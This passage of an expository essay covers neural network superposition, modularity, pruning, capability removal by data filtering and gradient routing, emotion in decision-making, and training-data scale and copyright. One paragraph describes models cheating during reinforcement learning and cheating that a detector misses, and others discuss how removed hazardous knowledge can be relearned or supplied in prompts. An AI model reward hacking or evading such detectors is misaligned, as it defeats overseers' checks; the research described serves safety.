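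- Feature A: (1, 0)
- Feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network measures how far the neurons' combined activity points in that feature's direction and treats negative results as zero. When only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, which counts as zero, so there is no error. When A and B are present together, the result for each is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely occur together, as is true of most things people write about. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves.

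If an engineer removed the second neuron, B and C would both become (−0.5, 0), and the network could no longer distinguish them. Neither neuron belongs to any one feature. In a large model, each neuron may help represent many features, so there may be no group of neurons an engineer could remove that holds only the model's knowledge of chemistry.

Even where researchers have found a part of a network with a clear job, the network may not reuse that part as an engineer would. Salatiello describes experiments that identified the subnetworks responsible for particular subtasks and found that the networks did not reuse them when the same rules came up in a new combination.

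Despite superposition, engineers can still swap parts that they built to be separate, such as a whole expert, without understanding what is inside them. Superposition does limit how finely they can work, because the features within each expert are as tangled as in any other network. Some learned parts also have fairly clear jobs, such as the induction heads Salatiello mentions, which help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Engineers could encourage more such parts by penalising long connections during training, which has the same effect in artificial networks as in Clune and colleagues' simulations. Brains are not clearly more separable, since many of their neurons also respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

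### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps for a while, but then a more general method that can use more computation overtakes it. He gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, engineers who design a mind with separate modules for language, memory and reasoning are building in guesses that more training would improve on.

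The results above give him some support. Retraining on everything produced better code than a separate code expert, and joint training beat FlexOlmo when both used the same data. Salatiello, who favours modular designs, reports that these designs are good at combining known skills in new ways only when designers know how the task divides and assign the modules accordingly. Nobody knows this for most of what a general intelligence has to do.

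His main reply is that scaling up is expensive, uses a lot of energy and has nearly exhausted the public text on the internet. Those are good reasons to want an alternative, but they are not evidence that modules would provide one.

Mixtures of experts are a better reply. Engineers choose to divide the model into experts, but each expert's role emerges in training, and the purpose of the division is to let a model grow larger for the same computation. Sutton's argument counts against modules whose contents people design by hand, but has little force against structure that helps a general method scale. The separately trained experts fall in between, since people chose their subjects. Their advantage is that they are easy to update, and Sutton's argument does not count against that because it concerns which methods eventually perform best.

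### What the no free lunch theorem implies

People who favour specialised parts sometimes appeal to the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. In its version for learning, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted as equally likely.

Suppose a learner must answer yes or no for each of eight possible inputs and has seen the correct answers to six. The other two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four combinations are equally likely, any rule for guessing will get one of the two right on average. A learner can do better only if some combinations are more likely than others and its assumptions about which ones are roughly right. These assumptions are its inductive bias.

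Salatiello infers that good inductive biases must be specific to particular problems, and that engineers should therefore build specialised modules instead of one uniform architecture. The theorem implies that a learner needs assumptions, but not that each practical problem needs a different learner. The problems people care about come from one world with many regularities. For example, nearby points in an image usually have similar colours, and words keep their meanings from one page to the next. A single learner whose assumptions fit these regularities can beat others on nearly all such problems, though it does worse on problems that nobody will ever have.

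The theorem also applies to modular systems. A set of specialists with a router is a learning method, so averaged over all possible problems it does no better than a uniform network or guessing. It can do better in practice only if the router's assumptions about when to use each specialist fit the real world. The same point limits Tooby's iron law, because a program that is good at one task must be bad at some other conceivable task, but not necessarily at one a person would want to do.

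There is a better mathematical argument for parts, which Salatiello also describes. Many real quantities depend on their inputs in stages. Suppose that eight inputs combine in pairs, the four results combine in pairs, and the last two combine into one answer. To approximate an answer with an error of ε, a network with a single layer of neurons may need on the order of

ε^(−8/*m*)

of them, where *m* measures how smooth the function is. A deep network that follows the same stages needs only about

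7 · ε^(−2/*m*)

because there are seven places where two things combine, and it can learn each of them as a small problem with two inputs. For an error of 0.1 and *m* = 1, that is about 700 neurons instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. Ordinary deep networks get some of this benefit already, since their layers can follow such stages. But the result only holds if the connections that the problem requires are present in the network, and an engineer who leaves out connections to make the parts more separate may remove some that it needs.

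## Removing parts and abilities

Pruning a mind can mean three things. Designers can leave out functions that a body needs and a machine does not, such as hunger. They can shrink a trained network by deleting weights, layers or experts, in the hope that it will do the same work with fewer computing resources. They can also try to make a system lose, or never gain, a particular body of knowledge or skill, which is called capability removal. Shrinking succeeds if the network behaves as it did before, while capability removal succeeds if one ability disappears and the others stay, so good results with one are weak evidence about the other.

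### Deletion in brains and cave fish

Brains also prune themselves, building more connections than they keep, much as an engineer trains a large network and then cuts it down. In 1979 the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in the frontal cortex of people who had died at different ages. Synapse density peaked at one or two years old, at about 50% above the adult average, so it falls by roughly a third from its peak as a child grows up.

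Evolution can delete whole organs. The Mexican tetra is a river fish, but some populations colonised dark caves and lost their eyes. In 2015 Damian Moran and colleagues estimated that vision takes about 15% of the resting energy of a one-gram tetra and 5% for a larger one, which is a lot for an organ that is useless in the dark. The deletion is incomplete, though, because cave fish embryos still begin to form eyes, which then degenerate. When Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and William Jeffery transplanted the lens of a surface fish into a cave fish embryo in 2000, an eye grew.

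An engineer can copy a network, delete part of it, run a thousand tests and restore the original file the same afternoon. Biology cannot test a deletion on a copy and then undo it. When a mutation damages one cave fish's eyes, its neighbours keep theirs, so selection does compare the two versions. But if the deletion is a mistake, its carriers die or fail to breed, and once it has spread through a cave, the fish have no stored version to go back to. A child has only one brain, with no spare to test a deletion on or restore.

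### Choosing which weights to delete

The simplest way to shrink a network is to delete its smallest weights. But a small weight can matter a great deal if the network's error is very sensitive to it. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), therefore estimated how much each deletion would raise the error. If every weight *u* changes by a small amount δ*u*, the error *E* changes by about

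δ*E* ≈ Σ *g* · δ*u* + ½ Σ *h* · (δ*u*)² + terms for pairs of weights

where *g* is the slope of the error with respect to a weight and *h* is its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as that weight moves. Le Cun and colleagues pruned only after training had settled at a minimum, where the slopes are about zero, so the first sum disappears. They also assumed that the effects of separate deletions simply add up, which removes the terms for pairs, and they ignored higher-order terms. Deleting a weight changes it by −*u*, so each weight gets the score

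½ · *h* · *u*²

A weight of 2.0 with a curvature of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.125. Pruning should remove the weight of 2.0 first, although it is four times as large.

The procedure is to train the network, score its parameters, delete those with the lowest scores, retrain, and repeat. Le Cun and colleagues tried it on a network that read handwritten digits using 2,578 adjustable parameters. Their estimate of the damage stayed accurate until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters. With retraining, they could delete 60% with almost no change in performance, even on digits not used in training. Deleting parameters at random did too much damage to plot on the same graph.

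The scores also helped them redesign an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. They noticed that large groups of parameters had low scores and removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the network. Its squared error on the training digits rose tenfold, but it misclassified fewer new digits.

The assumption that the effects of deletions add up fails when weights work together. Suppose the error is ½(*u*₁ − *u*₂)² and both weights equal 1. Each has a curvature of 1 and a score of 0.5, so the method predicts that deleting both will raise the error by 1. The error actually stays at zero, because the two weights cancel each other out. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the curvature terms for all pairs of weights and reported that simpler methods, including Optimal Brain Damage, often remove the wrong weights. Their improvement is hard to scale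 up. A network with 2,578 parameters has more than six million such terms, and a model with seven billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹, so engineers have to approximate them.

### Removing layers and experts

Deleting scattered weights saves little time on most chips, which are built to multiply complete blocks of numbers. Much recent work therefore removes larger parts, such as whole layers. A transformer layer adds something to the representation it receives and passes on the sum. If the output points in nearly the same direction as the input, the layer seems to be doing little. One common method removes the layers whose input and output are closest in direction.

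Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several small language models, then retrained them on answers the intact models had written. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original score on tests that only required choosing among given answers, but 63.4% on tests that required writing a solution, a program or a summary.

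Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Random guessing on a four-choice test scores about 25%, so if the intact model scored 60%, guessing would "keep" 42% of its score. But the pruned models had also lost real skills. Shrestha and colleagues retrained some of them specifically on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. An intact Llama model solved 79.3% of the test problems. The pruned version solved 0.9%, and retraining raised this only to 51.5%. For a Qwen model, the figures were 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2%. A Mistral model solved 46.1% when intact and 11.3% after pruning and retraining.

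To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers removed one layer at a time and asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", checking only the first token of the answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of the Llama model caused many mistakes, even though the model didn't have to write a long solution. In Qwen, removing one particular layer made the model lose track of brackets when it wrote code, but summarization was affected much less.

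More retraining does not obviously fix this. Minitron, a public model made by removing half of a Llama model's layers, was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further on general instructions, it solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems, about half as many as the original Llama model. They treat this result as suggestive because Minitron's makers chose the layers and training data differently than they did, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible. Most of their own experiments had to fit on a single graphics processor.

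Removing experts from a mixture of experts has worked better. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by taking the tokens that the router sends to it and averaging

router weight × size of the expert's output

over those tokens alone. Suppose that one expert handles 1% of tokens, with a weight of 0.5 and outputs of size 10, and another handles 20% of tokens with a weight of 0.1 and outputs of the same size. The rarely used expert scores 5 and the busy one scores 1, so the busy one goes first. A method that counted only how often the router used each expert would do the opposite, and might delete a specialist.

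Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, two of the largest open models, without retraining them, and the models' accuracy at writing code fell by at most 2%. Earlier researchers had preferred to merge similar experts, which did better on multiple-choice tests but worse when models had to write text. If the router uses expert A for some tokens and expert B for others, a merged expert is a compromise for both sets of tokens. After pruning, the router can still control each remaining expert separately.

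Experts may be easier to remove than layers because they run in parallel. When one is missing, the router sends its tokens to another that does a similar job, while a missing layer affects everything after it. A small drop in performance on code is only weak evidence about other subjects, since the deleted experts may have helped with law or Portuguese. Removing experts mainly saves memory, because the model still runs the same number of experts for each token.

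These results show that pruning can cut hardware costs, but they give little support to the idea that it makes a system more intelligent. Le Cun and colleagues did get slightly better accuracy from a smaller network, but they had only about 9,300 training examples, and a network with too many weights for its data tends to learn quirks of those examples. Large language models train on far more text, and engineers who prune them are mostly trying to lose as little performance as possible.

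### Whether reasoning survives without knowledge

Karpathy has proposed a more ambitious kind of pruning, in which researchers would remove much of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of reasoning and problem-solving strategies. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives a model knowledge, and it makes the model intelligent by teaching it general procedures for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back because they rely on what they remember, and so do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

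A core of this kind would have to look things up, which models already do well. Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its prompt to working memory. In the same conversation, Patel estimated that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text, and about 320 kilobytes of working data per token in its prompt. A model therefore answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its prompt than when it was only in the training data.

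The best evidence so far on whether memorisation can be separated from reasoning comes from the AI company Goodfire. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature, as Le Cun and colleagues had, but averaged it over many texts and applied it to patterns of weights instead of single weights. Suppose a model has memorised a thousand passages, each with its own pattern, and disturbing a pattern badly damages only its own passage. If a pattern's curvature is 100 for its passage and zero for the rest, its average is 0.1. A pattern that helps a little with every passage, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Patterns with low average curvature are therefore more likely to hold memorised text, and researchers can find them without knowing what the model has memorised.

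Merullo and colleagues measured these patterns in OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and deleted the flattest ones from three of its 32 layers. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. For famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, although the researchers had not used any quotations to tune the edit. Other abilities fell by very different amounts:

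| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The first two rows are roughly what Karpathy would hope for, but the loss in mathematics is less welcome. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of a harder test fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science stayed at about 26%. The edit also affected facts unevenly. The model still knew most countries' largest cities, which come up often, but its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

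Merullo and colleagues are unsure why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms used for little else, which would also have a low average curvature. The loss may not matter much in practice, since a calculator can do arithmetic. But it shows that a rarely used ability is not necessarily memorised, so a method based on curvature can delete a rare skill along with trivia.

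The experiment also fell far short of producing a cognitive core. The edited model still answered most factual questions from memory, so nobody has yet seen how it would reason without that knowledge. It became worse at predicting ordinary text, with the typical probability it gave to the right token falling from about 5.3% to 4.4%. It kept its old score on logic puzzles, but Karpathy wants more than that, because he thinks a model with less knowledge might do better on unfamiliar problems.

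More generally, a reasoner needs some knowledge to know what to look up. A doctor who has never heard of a disease will not search for it by name, however well she reasons. A cognitive core would probably need a broad outline of most subjects, and it is unclear how much smaller that outline would be than what models know now. Karpathy says only that researchers should remove "some of the knowledge", which seems achievable.

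### Removing an ability after training

Several research groups have found parts of a network that a particular ability depends on. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces specific abilities to a small number of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Fu (2026), in *SCALPEL*, describes an ability as a simple pattern of changes spread across many layers, and reports removing such patterns while preserving other abilities. Both can be right, since a pattern can run through the whole network and still depend on a few heads. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) reviews studies in which removing a small fraction of the parameters damages one ability and leaves most general language skill intact. It also notes that companies usually compress or adapt a model before releasing it, so the weights in use differ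 from those the researchers examined.

Damaging an ability is easier than removing it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* makes this distinction, since it aims to locate abilities rather than to erase knowledge reliably. A model may fail a test because it no longer produces an answer, even though much of what it needs to do so is still in its weights. Later training can then restore the ability with far less data than the model first needed to learn it, a little like the cave fish that grew an eye once it had the right lens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from the literature that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Superposition is probably one reason, because weights that hold unwanted knowledge also hold other things.

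### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Engineers can avoid the problem by never letting the model learn the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack certain biological knowledge that could help someone do harm, and measured this with questions about related but harmless facts. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed any document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the documents used in pretraining. In another version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored many of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

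The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on the target questions. These results held through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. This is a serious gap in a safety measure, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other protections. The models' ability to use information in the prompt is also further evidence that a model can reason about facts it never learned, as a cognitive core would have to.

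Filtering whole documents wastes useful text, because a page of history may contain one paragraph of medicine. It can also miss short passages from which a model learns a lot. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to lack knowledge of medicine but not of biology, either by hiding the medical tokens or by leaving them in the input without training the model to predict them.

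The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in computation. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for using it on much larger systems. Medicine is easier to filter than some subjects, though, because it has a distinctive vocabulary.

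Every data filter misclassifies some documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the target documents only if more than half of what it flags is harmless. A less strict filter would remove less harmless text but miss more of the target documents, and large models can learn from very few examples.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

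Another approach is to let a model learn everything but control where it stores some of it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this by changing the usual training step to

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *m* is usually 1 or 0, depending on both the weight and the text. If *m* is 0 for most of the network whenever the text is about biology, then only the remaining weights can learn from that text, and engineers can delete those weights afterwards.

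Shilov and colleagues improved the method and tried it on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on the English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward network for biology. The model then learned in three ways:

1. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights.
2. The model read a tenth of the other articles with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
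3. The remaining articles updated everything, as in ordinary training.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The model then knew less biology than either of two models trained on filtered data, for the same level of general knowledge. It took 350 steps to relearn the biology, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 50 steps after a leading method of removing knowledge from a trained model. The technique also slowed learning in general, by the equivalent of 5 or 6% more computation.

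This method's most useful property is that it still works when some labels are missing. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. This works because the reserved weights, once they begin to specialise in Spanish, produce most of the response to any Spanish text, labelled or not, and so receive most of the updates from it. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not what they could do.

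*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to five billion parameters and gave each subject its own small module. The main test used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch the virology module on for a virologist and leave it off for everyone else. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. Switching on several modules at once did not make any of them work worse, although the model had never trained with all of them active.

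The removal was far from complete by Roland and colleagues' own measure, the share of the unmodified model's training that would be enough to predict a subject equally well. With half the labels missing, this share was 60% for the removed subjects, compared with 85% for a filtered model, so the new method removed more than filtering did. The figure is probably still high because small models spend most of their training learning ordinary English, which also helps them predict virology papers. It fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive later stages of training, such as training with rewards, and they expect no method to separate a dangerous ability cleanly from a useful one if the two overlap heavily.

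Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a model with two adapters, trained by reinforcement learning. When a detector flags an attempt as cheating, that attempt updates only the adapter that the engineers plan to remove, and the update is doubled so that the total update to the model stays about the same size. This could help with reward hacking, provided that cheating the detector misses also ends up mostly in the disposable adapter.

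A person can't choose to store a subject in a removable part of the brain, or give a colleague a version of themselves that never studied it. Being able to do this with designed systems is an advantage because it gives people more control over them. Removing virology from a model makes it safer to give to strangers, but no better at anything else.

### Functions that only a body needs

A machine can presumably do without the brain's control of breathing, digestion and body temperature. It is less clear whether it can do without the parts that control movement. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and adults with damage to it often have trouble with planning and language as well as movement. Doctors long regarded it as an organ for coordinating muscles, and a designer relying on that description might have left out most of the brain's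 neurons, including some that contribute to thinking. The few people born without a cerebellum develop slowly, but some eventually walk, talk and live fairly ordinary lives, so its contribution to thinking may be replaceable.

Sotala would leave boredom out of a designed mind. Whether fatigue can be left out too depends on why people get tired. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues reported that a day of demanding mental work raises the level of glutamate, a signalling chemical, in part of the frontal cortex. If mental fatigue exists to let the brain clear away such by-products, a machine has no use for it. Robert Kurzban and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2013, proposing that the feeling of effort tracks what else a person could be doing with the same mental resources. A machine does need something like that, because an agent that never abandons a hopeless approach will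 keep spending money on it. Engineers can set a budget or train the agent to give up, without copying the feeling.

The best-known evidence that emotion helps people make decisions comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a former accountant who had lost tissue there because of a tumour. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt, and could spend hours deciding where to eat. Damasio came to think that such patients lack "somatic markers", bodily feelings that past experience attaches to options and that steer healthy people away from bad choices before they have reasoned about them.

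Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this in 1994 with a card game in which players draw 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card wins $100, but occasional losses total $1,250 per ten cards, so players lose $250 on average for every ten cards they draw. In the other two, every card wins $50 and losses total $250 per ten cards, so players gain $250 on average. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the $100 decks.

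In 1997 the same group measured sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and started to avoid those decks before they could explain why. The patients never showed this response. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a mind that could reason but had no emotions would make poor decisions.

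Critics have found other explanations for most of this. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions during the game and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better, so they did not need an unconscious warning from the body. People whose nervous systems no longer produce normal bodily responses, such as sweating and changes in heart rate, have also played about as well as anyone else.

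Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed to the order of the cards. In the standard game, the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. In 2005 they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. On this reading, the patients had lost the ability to revise a value they had already learned.

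Lacking emotion can even help. Also in 2005, Baba Shiv, Bechara, Damasio and others gave players $20 and twenty chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. Each bet was worth $1.25 on average, so a player who wanted money should always have bet. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% of the rounds and ended with $25.70 on average. Healthy players bet in about 58% and ended with $22.80, largely because they became cautious after losing.

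These patients are not good models of a designed mind, because they lost part of a brain that had developed around emotions, whereas a machine can be trained without emotions from the start. But the card game does show that a decision-maker needs some quick way to value its options and to revise those values when the results change. AlphaZero values its options using its network's estimate of who is winning, and it did not need a fear of losing to do this. Its ability to revise those values is much weaker, because its network stops learning once training ends.

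## Training one system on the human record

AlphaZero could learn without human games because it could play millions of its own. A system probably couldn't learn contract law or the history of Peru that way, so engineers who want a general system train it on what people have written. People also learn from books, but the claimed advantage of designed systems is that one system can read far more than a person could in a lifetime, and engineers can then copy the result.

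### How much the models read

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to read them all. About 3,700 people could share the reading if each read for eight hours a day for seventy years, but none of them would know what the others had read.

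OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the sizes of their training sets, but other developers do, and the research organisation Epoch AI collects many of the figures. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the numbers for Meta's Llama 4 models. The technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) give the numbers for the models they describe.

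| Model | Year | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | About 40 trillion, including images and video | Stanford CRFM |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | About 22 trillion, including images and video | Stanford CRFM |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | *Kimi K2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
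| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | *Motif 3* |

These counts are only roughly comparable. Motif's tokens can span several words, so its 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion in the tokens other developers use. Meta said the data for the whole Llama 4 family contained more than 30 trillion tokens, so Scout may have been trained on some of it more than once.

Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be by far the largest training set, but OpenAI has said only that there were "trillions". Epoch seems to have inferred the figure from its estimate of the computation used, 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and this model uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, so that much computation would correspond to about 160 trillion tokens. If OpenAI spent much of it on reinforcement learning, the amount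 of text could be far smaller.

According to Epoch, the training sets of language models have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year. At that rate, they would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 200 trillion in two years, but the largest published size has only a little more than doubled in that time.

### One set of weights

No single computer could process this much text in a reasonable time. Engineers therefore run many identical copies of the model at once and pool what they learn after every step:

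1. Each copy reads different text.
2. Each copy calculates, for every weight, the slope of its own error.
3. The copies exchange these slopes and average them.
4. Every copy makes the same change to its weights, so they are all identical again.

With *K* copies, where *g*ₖ is the slope that copy *k* found for a weight *w*, the update is

*w* ← *w* − η · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_K) / *K*

If the copies read equal amounts, a single copy would have made the same change after reading all of the text itself. DeepSeek and others use more elaborate rules to turn the pooled slopes into an update, but the pooling works the same way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches contained 94.4 million tokens, which would take a person more than six months of non-stop reading. Training the model on all its data took at least 350,000 updates.

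Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital minds have a fundamental advantage because copies of the same mind can each learn different things and share all of it. People cannot pool knowledge by averaging their synapses, because each brain is wired differently and the strength of a connection in one means nothing in another. They have to pass on what they know through words and examples instead.

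Speech is a slow way to send slopes. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues studied 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second in all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, so one slope per weight, at 16 bits each, comes to about 26 trillion bits. Reading them aloud at that rate would take more than 20,000 years.

That comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because most of those bits add no information beyond what was already in the text. If each token carries 3.3 bits of surprise, the largest batch contains about 310 million bits, which a person could convey in three months of nonstop talking. The copies still finish their exchange in seconds, and none has to interpret what another meant.

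Pooling only works while the copies stay identical. Morrison and colleagues averaged separately trained models and got a very poor one, which shows what can happen once networks diverge. Pooling also normally stops when training ends, so what a model learns in one user's conversation does not reach the copies serving everyone else.

### What the weights keep

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has room for 1.12 trillion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that gives Patel's figure of about 0.07 bits per token. A good language model needs roughly two or three bits to record a token of ordinary English exactly. So even if the weights stored nothing but text, they could hold only about 3% of the model's training text.

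The true share is probably smaller, since networks don't use every bit. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no patterns to exploit, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate the 70-billion-weight model stores less than 0.02 bits per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has far more weights per training token, would store about 0.17 bits per token, assuming that a mixture of experts stores information equally well.

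A network has to predict far more text than it can store. This limit is partly useful because the network gains from learning rules that take up less space than the examples they cover. A table of sums for every pair of whole numbers below a thousand would have a million entries, while a rule for addition is much smaller. But the network loses information unevenly. It retains word for word the passages that appear on thousands of websites, but may keep almost nothing of a fact that appears on one page. Karpathy says that models can also recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after reading it, so they use some of their space on things not worth remembering.

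Karpathy told Patel that a random document from a pretraining set is "total garbage", often stock tickers and similar junk, and that models have to be enormous partly because they compress all of that too. With much better data, he expects that his proposed cognitive core could fit into a billion parameters. Patel thought the number might be much lower. If Karpathy is roughly right, the size of the human record is a poor measure of its value for training.

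### How much of the record they get

The phrase "the human record" suggests everything people have written down, but training sets contain much less. The best-known estimate of the total comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024), which starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The median for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, is 3,100 trillion.

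DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be about 6% of the indexed web, but much of the rest is spam, duplicates and boilerplate. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. That would leave between 50 and 200 trillion usable tokens, and DeepSeek's total is equivalent to between a sixth and two thirds of them.

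Training data covers some languages far better than others. Tamil has roughly 80 million speakers but accounts for less than a thousandth of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that most open training sets depend on, while English accounts for more than two fifths. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch with Tamil as its main language. Its developers combined 68 datasets, reused some of them several times, and had another model write instructions and conversations in Tamil. A larger model can use what it learned in English when it works in Tamil, but it can't learn what people have written only in Tamil and never put online.

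There may be more private writing than text on the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps such as WhatsApp about the same. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy, the text is probably of lower quality, and competing companies control different parts of it. Even using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half at the rate training sets were growing. Companies do train on data from their own platforms. According to Stanford CRFM, the Llama 4 data included public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant.

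Books and newspapers contain some of the best writing, but copyright limits their use. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Fair use is an exception in American law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, found for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought that authors with better evidence would often win. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised.

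These are trial courts, and higher courts may decide differently. So far, the American rulings have made it expensive to use pirated copies but have not forbidden training itself. If courts did forbid training without a licence, no developer could pay every author at anything close to the rate in Anthropic's settlement. If an average book has 100,000 words, the settlement covered about 67 billion tokens at just over two cents each. At the same price, 33 trillion tokens would cost about $740 billion. The settlement was for piracy, so it is a bad guide to what a licence would cost, and most web pages are worth far less than a book.

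### Whether the text is running out

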